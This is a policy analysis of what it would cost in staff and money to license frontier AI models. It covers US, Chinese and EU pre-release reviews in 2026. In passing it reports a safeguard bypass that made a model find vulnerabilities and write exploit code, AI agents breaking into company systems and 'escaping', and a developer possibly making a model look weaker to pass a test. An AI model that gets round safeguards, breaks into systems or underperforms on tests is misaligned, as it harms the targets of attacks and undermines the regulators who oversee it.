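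The center also had three heads in four months. Collin Burns left within a week of his appointment in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers in the government, left at about the same time as Fall.

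By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics worry that politics could alter the center's findings. ABC News reports that others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. A licensing agency under the same arrangement would have a worse problem, because the president's staff could influence which companies got permits.

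The British institute is a better guide to what a well-funded testing body can do. By the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models. But it can't refuse permission, so it doesn't need the hearing officers, investigators and trial lawyers that a licensing agency would need.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, fine providers and order a model off the European market. Its staff also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, so only some of them work on the safety of the largest models. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help on risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

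### Official cost estimates

| Proposal | Main work | Estimated or authorized cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (July 2025 version) | Receiving incident reports, investigating, enforcing | $2 million |
| California AI Safety Commission | Registering companies, certifying them yearly, delaying some new capabilities | Tens of millions of dollars |
| House bill on CAISI (June 2026) | Testing and standards | $20 million |
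| Great American AI Act draft | Testing, standards, licensing auditors | $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Writing rules, licensing auditors, reviewing reports, advising on emergency orders | No amount |

The smallest estimate is for SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight posts and some outside consultants, or about $250,000 a post. The department said it could not do the work without new funding.

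The eight posts were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. None was for someone who could test a model, because the department would only receive reports and act on violations. Eight posts is a rough minimum for a registration system, in which officials read companies' reports but companies do not wait for approval.

A proposed California ballot initiative would come much closer to licensing. It would create a seven-member commission to register frontier AI companies, certify their safety plans every year and review notices of planned increases in their systems' capabilities. The commission could sometimes delay those increases. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the cost would probably be "tens of millions of dollars annually", though the figure would depend on how many companies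 the commission covered and how it used its powers.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because he thought it was too early to know the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts, again because nobody knew how many the center needed, according to Roll Call.

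The Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, also proposed $100 million a year. The Cato Institute thought this would cover CAISI's forecast costs with a generous margin. But the draft only required the center to test models, set standards and license auditors. Deciding developers' applications as well would use up much of that margin. The center's provisions would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and good candidates might hesitate to take a job that could end so soon.

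The FRONTIER Act dropped most of this support. As introduced, it authorizes no money for the new Under Secretary's office and gives it no special hiring powers. The office could charge large developers fees, but only to offset the cost of the disclosure statements they would have to file. The Act's main rules would still be due within 180 days.

An authorization only permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill each year, and it often provides less than it authorized. For fiscal 2027, the Senate committee's bill has $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The House committee's version would cut a group of science agencies that includes NIST by 31 percent, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026).

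FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that in late November 2026 the Energy Department was still funded by a stopgap law that held spending at 2026 levels until December 11. Stopgap laws usually bar agencies from starting new activities. If Congress created a licensing agency while such a law was in force, the agency might have legal duties for months before it had any money.

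### The staffing sum

Reviewing the 240 applications in the running example, at 400 hours each, would take 96,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has about 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, leave, training and meetings, so the agency would need 60 reviewers. With 2,400 applications it would need 600.

The hourly rate charged by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and bills applicants for its time, can serve as an estimate of the agency's cost per hour. In fiscal 2025 the rate was $318, which was meant to cover salaries, support staff and overheads.

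| Hours per application | Reviewers for 240 applications | Cost | Reviewers for 2,400 applications | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | $8 million | 150 | $76 million |
| 400 | 60 | $31 million | 600 | $305 million |
| 1,600 | 240 | $122 million | 2,400 | $1.2 billion |

At California's figure of $250,000 a post, 60 reviewers and 60 support staff would cost a similar amount, $30 million a year. Neither estimate includes the computing power for testing models, which could be expensive if testers had to run many copies of a model for days.

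If each application took 400 hours to review, CAISI's current $10 million would pay for about 79 reviews a year and leave nothing for its existing work. The $20 million in the House bill would pay for about 157. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act would pay for nearly 800, enough for 15 developers but not for 150.

The 60 reviewers would be enough only if applications arrived evenly. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft sets a time limit of 60 days. One reviewer works about 263 hours in that time, so each application would need at least two people. In an average period, about 40 applications would be open, and 60 reviewers could just keep up. But developers often release models within weeks of their rivals. If 60 applications were open at once, the same reviewers would need about 90 days. The agency would need about 91 reviewers to meet the deadline, and some of them would have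 little to do in quiet months.

The Center's draft also requires three judges for each application. If each judge spent 20 hours on a case, the agency would need nine more full-time officials. It would also need people to hear appeals, find undeclared training runs and inspect developers that already had permits.

One check on the 400 hours is a recent review of OpenAI's monitoring system, for which two researchers had three weeks, or about 240 hours between them. At 400 hours, a permit review would be less than twice as long. But the four permits for one model would share much of the same evidence, and their reviews would total 1,600 hours, or one person working for a year.

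If the agency had six people for each of 15 developers, as METR had at Anthropic, it would need 90 people. In the running example, each developer submits 16 applications a year, which would occupy four reviewers, or 60 across all 15 developers. By the METR comparison, 60 looks low for an agency that wanted to understand each company as well as each model.

### How long drug, reactor and export reviews take

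Export licensing is the quickest of the main American comparisons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also drafted the abandoned reporting rule for training runs, decided about 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and took 38 days on average. It had roughly 500 to 600 employees. If all of them had only reviewed licenses, each application would have received at most about 25 hours of their time, not counting reviews by other departments. At that rate, the 240 AI applications would need four reviewers.

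But officials reviewing an export application usually decide whether a known product may go to a named buyer, and they can compare the application with thousands of earlier ones. A permit for a collection of chips might be similar, since the main questions would be who owns the chips, where they are and how well the site is guarded. A permit to deploy a new model would require officials to judge dangers that nobody has seen before.

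The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends far more time on each product. It takes up to 60 days, as long as the Center's draft allows for a whole decision, just to decide whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. It then aims to finish a standard review in ten months, or a priority review in six.

The FDA's fee for a new-drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. At the nuclear regulator's hourly rate, that would buy about 14,700 hours of review, 37 times the assumed 400. The comparison is rough because the FDA uses the fees for more than reviewing that one application. If the 60 deployment permits in the running example each needed that much work, the agency would need about 550 reviewers for them alone.

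Reactor reviews can take years. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff finished their safety review in August 2020. NuScale said it had spent more than two million hours preparing the application. In 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for new reactors, which is nine times the 60 days in the Center's draft. AI developers may also change a model every few weeks, while a reactor's design stays fixed during a review.

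An average of 400 hours per permit is therefore plausible only if most permits are simple. For each model, the agency might spend 50 hours on the hardware permit, 150 on the permit to hold the weights, 400 on the training permit and 1,000 on the deployment permit, for the same total of 1,600. If the training and deployment permits each took 1,600 hours, each model would take 3,400 hours and the agency would need about 128 reviewers.

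Backlogs have occurred at well-established agencies too. Before 1992, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of export applications were stuck at the Bureau of Industry and Security because of turmoil at the agency. Companies could not legally ship until they got an answer. Developers who needed a license to train would likewise have to wait whenever the agency lost staff or its leaders disagreed.

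### Who would pay

In 1992, Congress began letting the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency used the money to hire about 600 more people. Within a few years it had cleared most of its backlog. The law also requires Congress to keep up its own contribution, so lawmakers can't replace public money with industry money. The fees came with performance goals, including targets for review times.

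Deadlines can lead to worse decisions, though. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, found with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, reviewers with a 60-day limit on AI applications could make their worst decisions in the last week, when they have to choose between approving a model they don't fully understand and refusing it without a good reason.

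The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it oversees, partly by billing for reviewers' time. This gives it little financial reason to finish quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security may not charge for license applications, so it depends on Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee would give it $414.2 million for fiscal 2027, according to the committee's Republicans, more than double its 2025 budget.

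An AI agency could easily cover its costs from fees. At $318 an hour, a 400-hour review would cost about $127,000, and a developer with 16 applications would pay about $2 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's "very large" developers have each spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so that would be less than 0.1 percent of their yearly spending. The same $2 million would be 4 percent of the spending of a start-up that spends $50 million a year.

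The California initiative avoids this problem by charging each company in proportion to its size, with yearly assessments of up to 0.5 percent of its California revenue. A company with $10 billion in California revenue would owe up to $50 million, so two or three companies could pay for the whole commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state could also lend the commission up to $10 million to get started, which it would have to repay with interest within three years of the first assessments.

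Depending on so few payers is risky. The agency could lose a third of its income if one of three companies moved its business elsewhere, and its officials would know that when they reviewed that company's applications. The FDA, by contrast, collects fees from hundreds of companies. An AI agency could reduce the risk by keeping a reserve or getting part of its budget from Congress.

A reserve would also help during a government shutdown. When federal funding lapsed for 43 days in late 2025, the FDA kept reviewing many drug applications with fees it had already collected, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. An AI agency without a reserve might have to stop work, which would delay developers' permits.

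### Can the government build this capacity?

The best-known doubts come from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2023 essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University and elsewhere. They asked whether the executive branch had the capacity to carry out a rule as well as write it. They concluded that no agency was well placed or had the resources to conduct audits, and that private auditors might not be independent.

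They also warn that the scope of AI rules tends to grow, and that agencies would have to apply standards that experts disagree on. Without enough capacity, licensing would be for show, or could do harm by protecting established companies from new competitors. They advise Congress not to create a single new agency for AI, and would instead start with reports of harmful incidents and government oversight of private audits, which would inform officials about new risks before they tried to approve or refuse applications.

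Some of this has changed since 2023. The British institute shows that a government can assemble a capable testing staff in a few years, and CAISI has tested models from the leading American companies. But CAISI's budget and its loss of leaders in 2026 support Guha and colleagues' main point. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly complains that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret and that the government has too few experts to brief policymakers on the rest.

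Their advice against a new agency is less convincing for the largest training runs. A hospital's regulator may be the right body to judge AI that reads X-rays, but no existing regulator covers a general model before anyone has decided how to use it. A small office with a narrow legal duty would also be less likely to grow into the "super-agency" they fear. Starting with incident reports would be cheaper, judging by California's eight posts, but those reports arrive after a model is in use.

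In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare AI with drugs in more detail. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed to the next step. They argue that it works for drugs because certain conditions hold, and each condition affects how many staff an agency would need.

A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same throughout its trials, so the FDA can rely on results from years earlier. But an AI model can change after testing, and companies other than its developer may add tools or train it further. Reviewers would have to decide repeatedly whether earlier evidence still applied.

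Possible harms also have to be reasonably well understood. Drug reviewers know, for example, that many medicines damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure that risk. Clinical trials include enough patients for reviewers to estimate how often a side effect occurs. Carpenter and Ezell write that with frontier AI, officials may not know which harms to look for, let alone how likely they are. At least in the early years, an agency could not rely on junior staff with a checklist to assess these harms.

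The regulator must also be able to detect when companies are developing and testing products. Drug trials need hospitals, doctors and funding bodies, all of which would notice an illegal trial. Insurers generally don't pay for unapproved drugs, so they do some of the enforcement for the FDA. An AI agency would get less help of this kind, so it would need more enforcement staff.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when a few large companies dominate an industry, which is encouraging because a 10^26 FLOP threshold would cover about 15 developers. Drug companies have a reason to keep a good reputation with their regulator because they regularly have new products awaiting approval. Frontier developers release models even more often, so they would have the same reason to be honest.

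Another point in favour is that the company pays for most of the work. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main cost of drug approval is the experiments a company must do first, and the regulator's decision costs much less. If developers ran the required tests to an agreed standard, reviewers could spend their time checking the results and repeating a few of the tests. They could get more done in the 400 hours, provided they were skilled enough to notice a badly designed test.

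Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA would work poorly for AI, but that better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of the problems. The FDA's standards also developed gradually, as pharmacology and clinical trials improved. This supports starting with the few developers above a high threshold. The agency would then need only 15 reviewers to handle 60 applications a year in the first stage.

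### Hiring and keeping reviewers

The reviewers would need rare skills, including testing a model for dangerous abilities, judging whether its weights are secure and reading the logs of a training run. Most people with these skills work outside government, according to a report on emergency staffing from the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while the government's teams are usually small and overworked.

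The ordinary federal pay scale tops out at a little under $200,000 a year. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times that, including shares. The institute thinks that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive for the government, and probably impossible under existing pay limits.

For a small agency, the legal limit on pay matters more than the money. Paying each of 60 reviewers an extra $200,000 a year would cost $12 million, which the developers' fees could cover. Doing the same for 600 reviewers would cost $120 million, more than CAISI's entire yearly budget in the draft Great American AI Act. That draft would have allowed CAISI to pay technical experts more than the ordinary scale, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

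Hiring is also slow, and even the government's faster routes usually take three to six months. A Secret security clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for the rules, so many of the people needed to write them would arrive around the time they were due.

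CAISI hires only U.S. citizens and requires them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST. The citizenship rule excludes many AI experts in the United States. The San Francisco office at least puts government jobs near the companies where most candidates work.

Conflict-of-interest rules put off other candidates. AI researchers often hold shares or stock options in their employer, and may have to sell them before they can work on matters that affect the company. The rules could also limit where they work after leaving government. They matter because a reviewer with OpenAI shares would gain if the agency turned down a rival's model. But Burns's departure suggests that a candidate's past employer can cause trouble even without a financial conflict.

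Losing staff to industry would reduce the number of applications the agency could handle. Suppose a quarter of the 60 reviewers left each year, and it took six months to hire each replacement and another six to complete their security clearance and training. The agency would then be short of 15 reviewers at any time and could finish only 180 of the 240 applications. It would need about 80 positions to keep 60 trained reviewers at work. Those who left would also take their knowledge of the agency's methods to the companies it reviewed.

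The agency could bring in outside experts, but each way of doing so has limits. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to an agency and share the cost, but companies cannot. Agencies can hire consultants from companies, but may not give them work that regular employees do, which would probably rule out reviewing applications. Schedule A hiring allows a wider range of work, but the government must pay the whole salary.

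The Institute for Law & AI recommends giving the government a new power to hire AI security experts and creating a reserve corps of specialists with security clearances, whom it could call up in a crisis. If a licensing agency could use such reservists when many applications arrived together, it could employ 60 permanent reviewers instead of the 91 it would need for a busy period. But if most reservists worked for developers, the agency would have to find enough who had no connection with the applicant or its competitors.

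The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a research center that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organization would run, as with some of the national laboratories. Staff at such centers are not civil servants, so the center could pay them more and hire them faster. The center could test models and advise on applications, but government officials would still have to make the final decisions and would need enough technical knowledge to recognize its mistakes.

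## What has happened when governments reviewed AI models before release?

The staffing estimates depend on a guess about how long a review takes, but a few governments have now reviewed real models. In the summer of 2026, the U.S. government kept Anthropic's two newest models from the general public for 18 days and delayed an OpenAI release for 12, without published rules. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a review before opening a chatbot to the public, and it has approved hundreds of services. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to order a model off the market, but by early December it had only asked questions. All three review models after they are trained, and none requires permission to start training.

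### Voluntary testing and the June 2 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. The Trump administration had spent its first year undoing earlier AI safety rules. But by early May it was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted early access to models without the power to block their release. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating, partly to head off harsher measures.

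On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Under the new agreements, developers may give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who stole it or got around its safeguards.

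President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still under development counted as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The section on the framework rules out any reading that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

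The 30 days were a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen cyber defense. Because the order focuses on hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered.

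The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other weaknesses in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the order relies on existing budgets. Agencies that collected sensitive details about models would also become targets for attackers.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

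Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Under export control law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern.

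The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then repeated the work on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

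If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. But the comparison is simple to run, and a reviewer would want the result before withdrawing a model.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned the next day.

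In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding seems to conflict with the directive, since the old safeguards were in place on June 12.

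Government testers had also examined Fable before its launch. Anthropic says that it, the U.S. government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This work didn't protect the company when a narrower technique was found three days after release. A license wouldn't protect a company either unless the law specified which later discoveries could justify suspending it.

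Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since proposed a way to grade such discoveries. A bypass would score higher the further it took an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it worked for, the less effort it needed and the easier it was to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison holds up. An agency could adopt a similar system but would need its own testers to do the scoring, since a developer will tend to grade its own flaws leniently.

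### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos received partial clearance, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had asked it to start with a limited preview. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

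TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing a report in The Information, says the administration would approve customers for the GPT-5.6 preview case by case. The eligibility criteria were not publicly known. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, close to the order's deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that this came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text and that several senators had written to ask about it.

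The framework's place in the government became less clear during the autumn. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, while CAISI's staff began reporting informally to the White House. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the White House accord, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Congress had begun asking in August why CAISI's reports on AI systems no longer appeared.

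### Was this a license?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to any other developer that considers refusing. The Center worries most that a president could abuse this power, for example by giving his own party early access to a new model before an election and withholding it from the other, without anyone outside knowing.

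The administration describes the same events as cooperation. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, and officials justified the controls by citing the risk that hostile users would get past the safeguards. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI also called its preview voluntary, according to Fortune.

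The word "license" is literally correct for Anthropic's two models. In his June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told the company that a license was "no longer required" to export them. The license requirement contradicts the executive order less directly than the Center for American Progress claims, because the Commerce Department used export powers it already had. The order's disclaimer covers only the section on the voluntary framework, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched.

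The case that OpenAI also needed permission is weaker, because it depends on why the company agreed. OpenAI had just seen the government shut off a competitor's best model, so a request would have been hard to refuse. But it might also have agreed because it shared the concern or wanted the government as a customer. The government's response to a developer that declined to submit a covered model would be stronger evidence.

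The critics mostly object to the lack of a law rather than to review itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

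### Speed, technical skill and secrecy

The American reviews were fast compared with those of the licensing agencies described earlier. Anthropic waited 18 days for full clearance and OpenAI waited 12, compared with the 60 days in the Center for AI Policy's draft. If each of the 60 models a year in the running example took 12 to 18 days to review, an average of only two or three would be under review at a time.

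That speed probably depended on how few cases there were. The Commerce Secretary signed the letters himself, and Anthropic says it worked on the June order with the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, among others. Officials at that level could not give the same attention to a new model every week. Neither case was a complete review, because the officials were concerned with hacking.

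The evidence on governments' technical skill is mixed. CAISI was able to test Fable's safeguards within two weeks, which a government without such a team could not have done. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to judge than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at whether an agent had finished its task. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

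Tests also go out of date quickly, and once every new model passes a test, reviewers can't use it to judge which model is more dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

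American work on new tests has also been slow. CAISI announced a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and the partnership published its first benchmark more than a year and a half later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful ends. The roughly 30 models Scale tested got about half of them right, and the best got about 67 percent. Many answered even when they had recognized that a question could be dangerous. The results could help an agency set a pass mark for safeguards, though only in chemistry.

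The government also treated the two companies inconsistently. It imposed a legal order on Anthropic after release but made a request to OpenAI before release. GPT-5.5, which according to Anthropic could do everything in the Amazon report, stayed on sale throughout. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since Mythos 5 was a more capable model and the report concerned Fable. But the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, so people suspected a grudge. Published criteria would have let the administration respond to that suspicion.

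There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Scale keeps its chemistry questions unpublished because models learn tests that circulate widely, and a developer who knew the hacking threshold would know exactly how weak to make a model look. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, so the government could keep the test classified and still publish who decides, how long they have, what a developer must submit and how the developer can appeal.

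An agency that depends on voluntary access also can't plan its work, and it may lose access to the models it most needs to see. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. By December, the institute was publishing results on OpenAI's models again.

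### China's filing system

China has the largest working system of prior review. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service open to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which covers most general chatbots. The Chinese term for the filing means "filing" or "putting on record", but it works like a license because a company can't legally launch such a service until the regulator has accepted its filing.

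The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. A company tests its own model or pays another firm to do so. It then sends the provincial office its assessment report, its terms of service, the rules it gave the workers who labelled its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. Provincial officials review these documents and test the model with their own questions, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that builds an application on another company's approved model can use a shorter registration with the provincial office.

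TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, lists 31 kinds of risk that companies must test for, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. Each company must write at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and test its model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In a second set of questions, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Companies must also sample their training data and drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

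Most of this is easy to check, which helps explain how the regulator can review so many models. A sample of 1,000 questions gives a reliable estimate of how often a model answers acceptably, and a model that did so only 87 percent of the time would pass fewer than one time in 300. However, a passing model may still give 100 bad answers in 1,000. That might be tolerable for rude or politically awkward replies, but not for instructions on making a weapon, because one complete answer could be enough for someone to build it.

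China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and about 600 by late 2025. The 2024 number is close to the 240 applications a year in the running example, so a government can handle that many filings. But each Chinese filing covers a whole service, while the 240 applications cover only 60 models, with four permits each. The regulator doesn't say how many services it refused or how many officials did the work.

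The rules set no deadline for the review, and companies describe waits of several months. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials had audited one firm's model in the firm's conference room. The firm failed its first attempt for reasons it did not fully understand, so Washington is not alone in giving unclear grounds for refusal. The firm then asked other companies for advice and passed the second time.

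The standard recommends that companies watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it includes no tests for them. The Chinese record is good evidence that a government can review AI services in bulk when it can recognize a bad answer, but much weaker evidence that it can review models for the dangers an American license would address. The Measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing.

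### The European Commission since August 2026

The EU lets developers release models without prior approval, but they have continuing duties, and the Commission can act if they fail to meet them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3 percent would be $600 million, compared with $365 million for a full year of the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day.

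The Commission's AI Office first used the mildest of its new powers. On August 24, three weeks after gaining those powers, it sent formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release.

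The Commission then turned to the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had covered by mid-October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon her officials had sent both companies further questions on November 6. The officials asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

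In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. On that schedule, the proceedings would start about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The American government acted against Fable within three days of its release but gave few reasons. The Commission has taken longer because it is building a case that a company can contest.

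### What reviews at release imply for licensing training

| System | When officials get involved | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| American voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release to partners, or earlier if the developer asks | Only if the developer offers them |
| American export controls | When officials learn of a danger | Yes, where foreign staff have access |
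| China's filing system | After training, before public launch | No |
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of a developer learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Unclear, because research is partly exempt |

The European notification duty comes closest to registering a training run, because a developer usually knows before the run ends that it will pass the threshold, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Bloomberg's sources said that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. That argument might let the Commission reach models that are still inside a company, and the proceedings may settle whether it works.

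The American export controls affected a company's internal operations the most, because they barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the two models. Such an order could disrupt the training of a successor if the staff who build it use the current model in their work. But it applies to a model that already exists, so it gives officials no say over whether a training run should start.

Officials in all of these reviews could test a finished model. The Amazon researchers needed access to Fable to find the bypass, and Chinese officials grade a chatbot's answers. An agency deciding on a training license would have only plans, security arrangements and a prediction of what the model will be able to do. Release reviews are therefore a fair guide to how a deployment permit would work, but a poor guide to how long a training permit would take or how often officials would make the wrong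 decision.

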